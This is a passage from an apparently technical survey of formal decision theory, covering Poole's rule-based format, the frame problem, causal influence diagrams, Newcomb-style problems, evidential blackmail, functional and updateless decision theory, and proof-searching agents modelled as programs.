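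The rules must also be acyclic, which means that one can number the propositions so that the head of every rule has a higher number than anything in its body. A set of acyclic rules always has exactly one solution. By contrast, the cyclic rules "p ← ¬q" and "q ← ¬p" have two solutions, one in which p is true and one in which q is, and the rule "p ← ¬p" has none. Acyclic rules can still contain recursion through time, for example if the level at step 3 depends on the level at step 2.

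Poole also justifies acyclicity on practical grounds, since an agent can't base a choice on something that depends on that choice. The numbering places the agent's observations before the choices that use them, so it also fixes the order of moves, which synthesis tools specify in a separate setting.

Adding one of these rules can remove a consequence, whereas adding a sentence to K never removes anything from Cn(K). If "open ← reads-high" is the only rule for *open*, it follows that the valve is not open when the reading is low. Adding "open ← reads-low" removes that consequence. Poole's format does, however, avoid the problems caused by conditionals with false antecedents, because it evaluates each option in worlds where the agent picks it.

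### TANK as a rule set

For one step of TANK, nature has the alternative {high, low}, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent has one alternative for each reading, {open-if-high, shut-if-high} and {open-if-low, shut-if-low}, which gives it four pure strategies. There are nine rules:

- reads-high ← high
- reads-low ← low
- open ← reads-high ∧ open-if-high
- shut ← reads-high ∧ shut-if-high
- open ← reads-low ∧ open-if-low
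- shut ← reads-low ∧ shut-if-low
- cost-10 ← open
- cost-100 ← shut ∧ high
- cost-0 ← shut ∧ low

Nature's two picks and the agent's four strategies combine into eight worlds. Suppose nature picks *high* and the agent picks *shut-if-high* and *open-if-low*. The rules then derive:

1. *reads-high*, from *high*
2. *shut*, from *reads-high* and *shut-if-high*
3. *cost-100*, from *shut* and *high*

No rule derives *open*, so *open* is false. The pick *open-if-low* has no effect in this world, but it records how the agent would have responded to a low reading. A material conditional could not record this, because it would be vacuously true in this world whichever response the agent had picked.

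The same procedure gives the outcomes of all eight worlds:

| Strategy | Level high (0.3) | Level low (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open if high, shut if low | open, 10 | shut, 0 | 3 |
| Open if high, open if low | open, 10 | open, 10 | 10 |
| Shut if high, shut if low | shut, 100 | shut, 0 | 30 |
| Shut if high, open if low | shut, 100 | open, 10 | 37 |

Hutter's format gives the same costs, but here the rules are deterministic and all the randomness comes from nature's choices. To model a sensor that misreads the level one time in ten, we add a new alternative for nature, {sensor-works, sensor-errs}, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The rules for *reads-high* become "reads-high ← high ∧ sensor-works" and "reads-high ← low ∧ sensor-errs", and those for *reads-low* change in the same way. The expected cost of following the reading is then 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.7 ×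 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 per step, still less than that of always opening the valve.

Over three steps, an agent that may use all its readings needs fourteen alternatives, one for each situation in which it sets the valve. Together with nature's three, they produce 2^17 = 131,072 worlds. Poole regards this as a weakness, because whoever writes the problem has to separate every situation the agent might want to distinguish, even if a good policy ignores most of the distinctions. He therefore adds a dynamic version, in which the problem lists what the agent will have observed at each decision. A strategy is then a set of acyclic rules that may use only those observations. The two rules "open(T) ← reads-high(T)" and "shut(T) ← reads-low(T)" state TANK's best policy for any number of steps. In this version only nature's picks generate worlds, so three steps produce eight.

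### NEWCOMB and the direction of a rule

The agent in NEWCOMB picks from {one, both}. If nature picks the forecast from {saw-one, saw-both}, the forecast is independent of the agent's choice, and the description cannot represent the predictor's accuracy. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, as in Savage's first table.

To include the accuracy, nature can pick *right* or *wrong* with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and rules can derive the forecast:

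- saw-one ← one ∧ right
- saw-one ← both ∧ wrong

This reproduces Savage's second table, so taking one box is now better. In these rules, the forecast depends on the choice, although the forecast comes first in the story. The sentence "the predictor foresaw one box if and only if the agent takes one box" has no direction, but a rule must have one, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the forecast depends on the choice.

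Acyclicity matters when an agent can read a perfect predictor's forecast of its action. The predictor follows the rule "saw-one ← one", and an agent that always defies the forecast follows "one ← ¬saw-one". If *one* is true, so is *saw-one*, and then nothing derives *one*. If *one* is false, so is *saw-one*, and then the agent's rule derives *one*. No world satisfies both rules. In reactive synthesis, this agent wins by falsifying the assumption about the predictor, whereas Poole's acyclicity restriction doesn't allow the problem to be written this way.

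### The frame problem

A description of what actions change doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem in 1969. It arose in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions that McCarthy had introduced in 1963.

Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, describes Raymond Reiter's later version. A situation is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is a predicate whose truth can vary between situations. An action theory typically contains axioms about the initial state, about when each action is possible, and about how actions change each fluent. Klassen notes that some researchers use such a theory to describe what the agent knows, while others use it to describe reality and add separate axioms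 for the agent's beliefs. Anyone who writes down K must also choose between these two uses.

Suppose a tank has three actions, *fill*, *drain* and *inspect*, and its theory contains two axioms about effects:

- High(do(fill, s))
- ¬High(do(drain, s))

Nothing follows about High(do(inspect, s)), even if the level was high in s. In some models of these axioms, inspecting a full tank empties it. A further axiom could state that inspecting leaves the level unchanged, but a theory with twenty actions and fifty fluents has a thousand pairs of action and fluent, and most of them would need such an axiom. Reiter instead uses one axiom per fluent, called a successor state axiom:

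High(do(a, s)) ↔ a = fill ∨ (High(s) ∧ a ≠ drain).

The axiom implies that every action except *fill* and *drain* leaves the level unchanged, without listing the others. Rintanen's planning formula has the same structure. The axiom's author must know everything that changes the level, so adding an action that pumps water out of the tank would mean revising the axiom.

In Poole's logic, two rules have the same effect. Suppose that water flows into TANK with probability 0.3 at each step, and that a high level now lasts until the agent opens the valve:

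- high(T) ← inflow(T)
- high(T+1) ← high(T) ∧ shut(T)

If the valve is always shut, the level is high with probability 0.3, 0.51 and 0.657 at the three steps, and the expected total cost rises from 90 to 146.7. If the valve is opened whenever the level is high, the expected total cost is still 9. Omitting the second rule would give the wrong cost of 90 for the always-shut strategy, because negation as failure would make the level low at every step without an inflow. In classical logic, omitting this frame axiom would leave the level at those steps undetermined.

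Actions with uncertain effects made the frame problem harder for earlier formalisms. Poole treats these actions as deterministic, with effects that depend on nature's choices. For a coin, nature chooses at each step which side would turn up if someone tossed it, and an untossed coin keeps its previous side. The simple solution to the frame problem therefore works within each world.

Whoever writes the problem still has to decide which of nature's choices repeat over time. Poole adapts an example in which a robot must paint a part, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then report that it is done. Nature chooses only once whether painting works, with probability 0.95 that it does, so a second coat never helps. If nature chose again for each coat, two coats would work with probability 0.9975. For the inspection sensor, nature does make a new choice at each inspection. The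 robot's best policy succeeds with probability 0.665 without an inspection, about 0.92 with one and about 0.947 with two. Because every further inspection helps a little and carries no penalty, the problem has no optimal policy until its writer adds a penalty for delay.

### Answers from a partial description

Poole's format requires a probability for each of nature's picks. It also excludes disjunctions from the rules, so one can't simply state that either the level is high or the sensor is broken. *A Modal Logic for the Decision-Theoretic Projection Problem* (Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer, 2015) allows any of the numbers to be missing. Its Stochastic Decision Logic describes partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent can't see the state directly and updates its probabilities after each action and observation. A sentence follows from K if it is true for every way of filling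 in the missing numbers.

K can contain laws about rewards, costs, the effects of actions and the probabilities of observations. Questions to K include whether the degree of belief in A is at least 0.9 after a given sequence of actions and observations, and whether the utility of a given sequence of actions is more than 6.

In their main example, a robot can grab an oil can, weigh it and drink from it. At first it gives probability 0.7 to the can being full, 0.2 to holding a can that isn't full, and 0.1 to neither. K doesn't specify how the 0.7 divides between holding the can and not holding it. The robot grabs the can and then weighs it, and the sensor reports a medium weight. Rens and colleagues show that K entails a degree of belief above 0.85 that the robot is holding the can. The calculation has three steps:

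1. Grabbing is possible only with an empty gripper. Afterwards the robot holds a full can with probability 0.8, holds one that isn't full with probability 0.1, and holds nothing with probability 0.1. The unknown division of the 0.7 has dropped out.
2. A medium reading has probability 0.2, 0.3 and 1/3 in these three cases.
3. By Bayes' rule, the robot is holding the can with probability (0.16 + 0.03) / (0.16 + 0.03 + 0.033), or about 0.851.

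The conclusion still follows if K specifies only that a full can gives a heavy reading with probability 0.7 and a medium one with probability at least 0.2. The probability of a medium reading then lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the degree of belief lies between 0.851 and 0.890. K also entails that drinking twice after grabbing the can has a utility of at most 7; the exact value is 6.925.

To test whether a sentence follows from K, the procedure adds the sentence's negation to K, breaks the result into simple parts, and turns the numerical parts into equations and inequalities. If these have no solution, the sentence follows. Rens and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates with the right answer. It evaluates only the action sequences someone asks about and does not search for a good policy.

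A partial description can be enough for a decision. Suppose an agent in TANK must set the valve without a reading, and K's only constraint on the probability of a high level is that it is at least 0.2. Opening has utility −10 and shutting has utility at most −20, so opening is better. If the lower bound were 0.05 instead, K would not determine which action is better, because shutting is better when the probability is below 0.1.

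Because Rens and colleagues set the frame problem aside, the rule for grabbing in their example doesn't depend on how much oil the can contains. So if the can on the floor isn't full, the robot still ends up with a full one with probability 0.8.

### States built from the agent's language

Both Poole and Rens et al. assume that whoever writes down the problem knows which propositions describe the situation and what each action does to them. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) assume less in *Constructive Decision Theory*. They point out that real options come as descriptions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", whereas Savage takes states and outcomes as given. In their theory, the agent chooses among small programs. A test is a sentence built from basic yes-or-no questions with "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice.

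With the test *high* and the basic choices *open* and *shut*, every program in TANK is equivalent to one of the four strategies in the table, so the agent only has to rank those four.

The central condition on this ranking is cancellation. If two equally long lists of programs prescribe the same basic choices the same number of times in every possible situation, the agent can't prefer every program in one list to its counterpart in the other. In TANK, "open if high, shut if low" and "shut if high, open if low" together prescribe one *open* and one *shut* at each level, and so do "always open" and "always shut". An agent that prefers "open if high, shut if low" to "always open" must therefore prefer "always shut" to "shut if high, open if low". Ranking these programs by expected cost satisfies the condition, since 3 + 37 = 10 + 30.

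Blume and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies cancellation if and only if maximising expected utility could produce it, for some set of states, set of outcomes, probabilities and utilities. If the agent can compare all programs, the states are the complete lists of answers to the basic questions that are consistent with its background theory. If it can't compare some of them, the theorem needs a stronger form of cancellation and several probability or utility functions. The agent then ranks one program at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every one of these functions.

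This theorem determines much less than Savage's. Even if we fix the costs in TANK, any probability between 0.1 and 1 that the level is high gives the same ranking of the four programs. The division between belief and desire is also partly arbitrary, because the proof first assigns a value to each combination of state and choice, and then defines the outcomes so that utility depends on them alone. Blume and colleagues conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

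#### When equivalent descriptions matter

Blume and colleagues apply their format to an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 34 of 100 surgery patients were alive after five years, and the other read that 66 had died. Each group read the radiation figures in the same form as the surgery figures. In the survival version 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version.

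Savage's format would treat the two versions as the same acts. If the language has separate tests for "34 are alive" and "66 have died", the tests are logically independent unless an axiom in the background theory connects them. A person may then rank the treatments differently in the two versions and still satisfy cancellation. Once the axiom is added, cancellation requires indifference between choices that the theory makes equivalent. To model agents that miss logical consequences, Blume and colleagues also allow nonstandard states, in which a test and its negation may both be true or both be false.

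*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the acts themselves in the agent's language. The act do(A) makes the sentence A true, and do(*true*) does nothing. Such a description may be vague. If a valve can be open, half open or shut, do(¬shut) doesn't specify whether it ends up open or half open. A selection function resolves this by mapping each state to the closest state in which A is true, as in Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals.

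The selection function can be recovered from preferences. If, starting from a shut valve, the agent is indifferent between do(open ∨ half-open) and do(half-open), half open counts as at least as close as open. Bjorndahl and Halpern add three axioms to cancellation:

- Making A true only where it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
- In any completely described situation, a vague act is as good as one of its more precise versions.
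- Closeness, as defined by these indifferences, is transitive.

They prove that an agent with complete preferences that satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it made each vague act precise with a selection function and then maximised expected utility. Two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can therefore disagree about raising the minimum wage to $15 because they differ about what else would change. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), they prove a similar theorem for sequences of acts.

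Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that people may respond differently to a law that every citizen receives at least $15 an hour and a law that every employer pays it. Their axiom about vague acts implies that an agent is indifferent between do(A) and do(B) whenever A and B are logically equivalent in the agent's language, as *open* and ¬¬*open* are. The axioms therefore allow framing effects like the wage example only when the modeller recognises two descriptions as equivalent but they aren't logically equivalent in the agent's language.

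In NEWCOMB, the selection function determines the answer to the disputed question of which choice is worth more. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and take the state where the agent takes both boxes and the predictor foresaw this. If the closest state in which the agent takes one box keeps the forecast fixed, do(one) leads to an empty box. If the same rule applies to the other states, do(both) is worth $1,000 more than do(one), whatever the agent's probabilities. If the closest state instead keeps the predictor correct, do(one) is worth $1,000,000 and do(both) $1,000.

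## Causal graphs: decision problems as variables and interventions

In Bjorndahl and Halpern's format, every agent has its own selection function, which determines what else would change if the agent acted differently. A causal graph shows which variables the agent's act influences, and replaces the selection functions with the single rule that only those variables can change if the agent acts differently.

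### Variables, arrows and decisions

Each variable is a node in the graph, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a cycle. The parents of a variable V are the variables with an arrow into V. For each combination of the parents' values, the description gives a probability distribution for V. The probability of a world is the product of these conditional probabilities, one for each variable.

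Influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces to work by Howard and Matheson in 1984, use such graphs for decision problems. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a version in which every arrow represents causal influence. It has three kinds of node:

- Structure nodes are ordinary variables, such as the level in TANK.
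- Decision nodes are variables that the agent sets. The arrows into a decision come from whatever the agent observes before making it.
- Utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent wants to maximise. No arrows leave them.

A decision node has no probabilities until the agent chooses a policy, which supplies them. One step of TANK has four nodes and four arrows: level → reading → valve, level → cost and valve → cost. Without the arrow from the reading to the valve, the graph would describe an agent that has to set the valve without seeing the reading.

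Everitt and colleagues prove that a test on the graph's arrows finds every observation that the graph alone shows to be useless. An observation fails the test if it can add no information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. In TANK, the previous step's reading would fail if an arrow ran from it to the valve, because chance sets the level anew at each step.

### Intervening on a variable

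An intervention sets a variable X to a value x from outside, whatever would normally determine it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the method, writes this as do(X = x). It has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow into X.
2. Set X to x.
3. Recompute the other variables along the remaining arrows, leaving their conditional probabilities unchanged.

Only variables downstream of X, those one can reach from X by following arrows, can change in step 3.

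Suppose someone jams the sensor in TANK so that it reads high. Step 1 deleted the arrow from the level to the reading, so the probability of a high level stays at 0.3, whereas an ordinary high reading would make a high level certain. The valve is still downstream of the reading, so an agent that trusts the sensor now always opens the valve, at a cost of 10 per step instead of an average of 3.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for an even smaller case, in which X and Y both copy a common cause that equals 1 with probability p. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p.

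One can also describe an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines X with a constant. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that in acyclic models this produces the same graph as deleting the arrows into X, provided the original graph has no superfluous arrows except perhaps into X.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three activities: seeing, doing and imagining. Ordinary conditional probabilities are enough for seeing, such as inferring the level from the reading. Doing also requires the arrows. Imagining means asking what would have happened, given what did happen. It generally requires a deterministic function for each variable, with all chance in separate variables, much like nature's choices in Poole's logic.

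### NEWCOMB as a graph

An ordinary influence diagram can't represent the predictor's accuracy in NEWCOMB. The agent observes nothing relevant, so no arrow enters its decision, and an arrow from the decision to the forecast would mean that the decision influences the past. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore gives the decision a probability distribution, like any other variable, and adds a common cause, the agent's predisposition. The predisposition has arrows to the decision and the forecast, and both of those have arrows to the money.

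Suppose the agent always follows its predisposition, and the predictor recognises either predisposition with probability 0.99. If the agent is predisposed to take one box with probability q, the predictor foresees one box with probability

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

To evaluate ONE, we delete the arrow from the predisposition to the choice and set the choice to ONE. The forecast is not downstream of the choice, so p stays the same and the expected payment is 1,000,000p. For BOTH, the same steps give 1,000,000p + 1,000, as in Savage's first table.

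The predictor's accuracy affects p, but p is the same for both options and cancels out of the comparison. With q = 0.9, p is 0.892, so BOTH is worth $893,000 and the other option $892,000. If the predictor were right 60% of the time, p would be 0.58, and BOTH would still be worth $1,000 more.

The two decision theories differ here as they did with hidden states. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that only evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about factors it does not influence. Both theories can use the same graph of NEWCOMB, whereas in Savage's and Hutter's formats the writer had to settle the causal question before calculating anything. The writer still has to draw the arrows correctly, and the probabilities don't determine which way they point. A graph with an arrow from the choice to the forecast can have the same 99%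 figures, and intervening there makes ONE worth $990,000 and BOTH worth $11,000. Poole's second set of rules for NEWCOMB corresponds to such a graph.

### Evidential Blackmail

Many philosophers reject the recommendation to take both boxes. Interventions lead to a less controversial recommendation in the Evidential Blackmail problem, also called XOR Blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014).

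An artificial share-trading agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts how the agent would respond to a message that asks for $100 million and explains the researcher's rule for sending it. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

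| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6%) | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses nothing |
| Scandal (0.4%) | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $150 million |

Suppose the message arrives. Conditional on paying, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million. Conditional on refusing, there is a scandal and the agent loses $150 million. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying.

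The causal graph has no directed path from the payment to the scandal, so intervening on the payment doesn't change s, the agent's probability for the scandal after reading the message. The expected loss in millions of dollars is 100 + 150s for paying and 150s for refusing, so refusing is better by $100 million whatever s is.

Over all cases, agents that would pay lose $100.2 million on average and agents that would refuse lose $0.6 million, although scandals are equally common for both. Paying looks better if we compare only agents that receive the message, because those that pay lose less. But an agent that would refuse receives no message and loses nothing in 99.6% of cases, and this comparison leaves those cases out.

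Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that an agent with enough self-knowledge learns nothing new from its own act. For instance, a smoker who already knows how strong their urge to smoke is gains no further evidence of a harmful gene by lighting a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that this defence fails here, because even an agent that is almost sure it will pay must conclude that, given the message, refusing would mean a scandal.

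Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case counts against evidential decision theory, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red. He forgets the first round before the second, and he knows that he responds the same way to every red light.

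If John doesn't pay, a red light makes the probability of torture 0.9. If he pays, the flashes are either red then red, or green then red. In the first case, the second flash is rigged and the probability is still 0.9. In the second, the flashes cancel out and the probability is 0.5. Paying therefore lowers his overall probability of torture without affecting the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation fails on one disputed view that limits what John can learn from a red light when he doesn't know which round it is.

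### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

In another problem from Soares and Fallenstein, two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0.

The causal graph has a node A for the agent's action, a node O for the opponent's action, and arrows from both to the agent's utility U. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Intervening on A leaves p fixed, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting.

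This graph allows four combinations of actions, but identical programs can produce only two of them. MacDermott and colleagues add the source code as a common cause of both actions. Conditioning on the agent's action A then gives the right correlation, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Intervening on A removes the link from the source code to the agent's action, so cooperating is again worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1.

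The result changes if the agent can rewrite its program before someone copies it. The program is then a cause of both actions, so causal decision theory recommends a version that will cooperate.

### A node for the algorithm's output

Soares and Fallenstein propose repairing the graph with a node A() for the output of the algorithm that both programs run, with arrows to A and O. Intervening on A() changes both actions together, so setting it to "cooperate" is worth 2 and setting it to "defect" is worth 1. Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory on such nodes. An agent following this theory asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results.

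In NEWCOMB, the node influences the choice and the forecast, so the expected payoff is $990,000 for ONE and $11,000 for BOTH. In Evidential Blackmail, the node represents the algorithm's response to the message. This response influences the payment and whether the researcher sends the message, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't condition on having received it. The expected loss is $100.2 million if the node is set to "pay" and $0.6 million if it is set to "refuse". Functional decision theory agrees with evidential decision theory on NEWCOMB and with causal decision theory on Evidential Blackmail.

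The node also represents a difference that the hidden states of Everitt, Leike and Hutter couldn't. The predictor in NEWCOMB responds to how the agent decides, but the parasite in their kitten problem does not. The graph for the kitten problem therefore has no arrow from the algorithm's output to the parasite, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5 and petting the kitten is better.

Suppose the opponent is an inexact copy that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. O then has two parents, A() and a random variable X. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is the better output whenever the two actions match more than 75% of the time.

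#### Which logical relations to draw

These calculations take the arrows from A() as given, but there is no agreed method for finding them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe two obstacles, one of which is recognising the algorithm in the world. A description of the world in terms of transistors or molecules doesn't identify the programs in it, and the opponent may run the same algorithm in another programming language or in a deliberately obscured form.

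The other obstacle is working out what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. If a deterministic algorithm outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" leads to a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. If the sum were 3159, both displays should presumably change, but it is much less clear whether 6288 + 1049 should change as well. Similarly, if an opponent relies on a rough model of the agent, or runs a different algorithm that usually gives the same output, the problem description doesn't determine how a change in A() would affect that opponent.

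Yudkowsky and Soares call finding these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A related approach searches for proofs about the agent's output instead of drawing a graph.

Physical graphs also simplify by representing the agent's action as a single node, although the action results from many small components. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat if it computes for too long. A graph that leaves out the transistors may omit this risk.

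### Graphs that include the mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues describe predispositions more systematically by giving every variable a second kind of parent, called its mechanism, which sets the variable's conditional probabilities. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In a mechanised graph of NEWCOMB, arrows run from the decision rule to both the choice and the forecast's mechanism, because the predictor adapts to how the agent decides.

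*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also uses arrows in the other direction, from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule that depends on it. If an agent in TANK can't see the level, its best rule is to open the valve only if the probability of a high level is above 0.1, so there is an arrow from the level's mechanism to the decision rule. If the agent can see the level, its best rule is the same whatever that probability is, so there is no arrow.

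MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised graphs to classify decision theories by how they calculate expected utility. An evidential theory conditions, a causal theory intervenes in a physical graph, and a functional theory intervenes in a graph that includes logical relations. Each has an updateful form, which evaluates the decision given what the agent has observed, and an updateless form, which evaluates the decision rule without conditioning on observations.

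The table includes a version of NEWCOMB in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

| Theory | NEWCOMB | Transparent version, box full | Dilemma between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | both | both | defect |
| Functional, updateful | one box | both | cooperate |
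| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

The standard evidential and causal theories are updateful, while functional decision theory is updateless. The updateless causal agent still defects against its copy because changing its own decision rule physically changes only one of the two machines. The updateless evidential theory agrees with functional decision theory in all three problems and needs only probabilities, so MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory.

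Mechanisms also help to state problems in which the agent sees a forecast of its own choice. Arrows from the forecast to the choice and from the choice to the forecast would form a cycle, which is why Poole's logic excludes the agent that defies a perfect predictor. There is no cycle if the forecast depends on the agent's decision rule instead of on the choice. Suppose an agent in the transparent version takes one box if and only if the other is empty. The predictor correctly foresees that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, and leaves it empty. The agent then takes one box, which doesn't falsify the prediction.

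### The case for intervening on the act

When critics object that causal decision theory's agents end up poor in NEWCOMB, causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They add that the dominance argument for taking both boxes presupposes the causal way of constructing hypothetical cases, because it changes the act while holding the forecast fixed. Their own comparison isn't neutral either, since it presupposes the logical arrows.

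Causal decision theory has a clear advantage in what the agent needs to know. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could in principle estimate an act's effect with a randomised trial, assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results. The assignment would have to come from outside the system, so that no predictor could foresee it. Nobody has described a comparable experiment for changing the output of an algorithm everywhere at once.

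Interventions also make the recommendation less sensitive to the agent's beliefs about itself. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a check-up costing $1,000. If the agent is almost certain that it will take $1, taking $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so conditioning on that act gives it a value of about −$900. An evidential agent therefore takes $1, which confirms its expectation. An agent that evaluates acts by intervention deletes the arrow from the cosmic ray to the act, and takes $100.

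Causal decision theory can also have foundations like Savage's. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) proves a version of Savage's theorem for an agent that doesn't know the causal graph. The agent has a probability for each possible graph and evaluates its acts as interventions.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares decision theories by adding a variable for the theory an agent follows and intervening on it. Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population to maximise average utility, and proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if the agents are right about the quantities their theory uses and that theory affects their utility only through their acts.

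NEWCOMB violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect how an agent decides. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor foresees the agent taking both boxes. Causal agents gain $1,000 by taking both boxes but lose $1,000,000Δ on average because the opaque box is more often empty, so they do better if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and causal decision theory does better, even if the predictor's record is excellent. If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity that the agent's decision theory affects, Δ could easily exceed 0.001, and evidential decision theory would do better.

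## Agents and worlds as programs: what can be proved about one's own output

The graphs of functional decision theory need arrows from an algorithm's output to everything that depends on it, and there is no agreed method for drawing them. From 2010 on, Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov and others on the forum LessWrong developed a format that needs no such arrows. The world is a computer program, the agent is a part of that program, and the agent has to prove for itself how the outcome depends on its act. (The abbreviation UDT in several of their titles stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009.)

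### A world without inputs

Let U be a program that takes no input and returns a number, the agent's utility. Somewhere in its code, U calls a subprogram A, which also takes no input and returns a number that stands for an act. In NEWCOMB, 1 stands for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes the problem as a program equivalent to this one:

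```
clear  = 1,000
opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
return opaque if A() = 1, otherwise clear + opaque
```

U runs A twice, first to predict A's choice and then to get the actual choice. The prediction is always correct because both runs execute the same code.

Since everything is deterministic, U returns one particular number, and its code settles which. The problem statement therefore contains no function from acts to outcomes. It has four parts:

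- the source code of U
- the source code of A
- the list of possible acts
- a formal system S that can prove sentences about what programs return, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers

A has access to the source code of both programs. A standard technique called quining lets a program refer to its own code. The background knowledge K consists of the axioms of S and the programs' definitions. For the agent, the decision problem is the set of theorems of S about "A() = a" and "U() = u".

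*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) argues that a problem statement should not specify how the outcome depends on the action, even if its writer could. Suppose the predictor runs a program A2 that computes the same output as the agent's program A from very different code. If the statement marks only the call to A as the action, the agent may hold the prediction fixed. If nothing is marked, the agent can prove that A2() = A() and conclude that the two change together. The proof serves the same purpose as the node for the algorithm's output. Because this format contains theorems but no causes, it can't express the causal decision theorist's objection that the prediction should stay fixed.

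TANK has to be adapted because U is deterministic and A observes nothing. For one step, A can return one of the four strategies for responding to the reading, and U can return that strategy's expected utility. S then proves what utility each strategy yields. The highest is −3, for opening the valve only when the level is high.

### Choosing by proof

Slepnev's first agent searches for proofs in S, up to a fixed maximum length, of sentences of the form

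A() = a → U() = u.

It then returns the act from the sentence with the highest u. In NEWCOMB, two of these sentences have short proofs:

1. If A() = 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and U returns its content. Hence A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.
2. If A() = 2, the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000 + 0. Hence A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

Neither proof looks inside A. The agent returns 1 and receives $1,000,000.

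The arrow is the material conditional. Because the agent takes one box, "A() = 2" is false, so the second sentence is vacuously true. But "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" is also vacuously true, and an agent that proved it would take both boxes. Slepnev explains that this can't happen if S proves only truths, because the agent would then receive $1,000 and the sentence would be false. The highest utility the agent finds is therefore one it will get, because it makes the antecedent true by choosing the corresponding act.

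The rejected acts also appear to have consistent consequences. Nesov notes that if the agent could prove two different utilities for the same act, it could prove that the act leads to a contradiction, from which it could derive any utility.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an act that provably leads to it. It returns the first such act it finds. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. No act provably yields 3, because the copies always do the same thing. Cooperating provably yields 2, so the agent cooperates.

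This algorithm can fail when it evaluates the options of a different program. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the payoff is 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low", and the program always returns "low". S proves that the program does not return "medium", so S proves that if the program returns "medium", the payoff is 3. If the algorithm evaluates "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the program's best act.

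### When S proves that the agent will not do something

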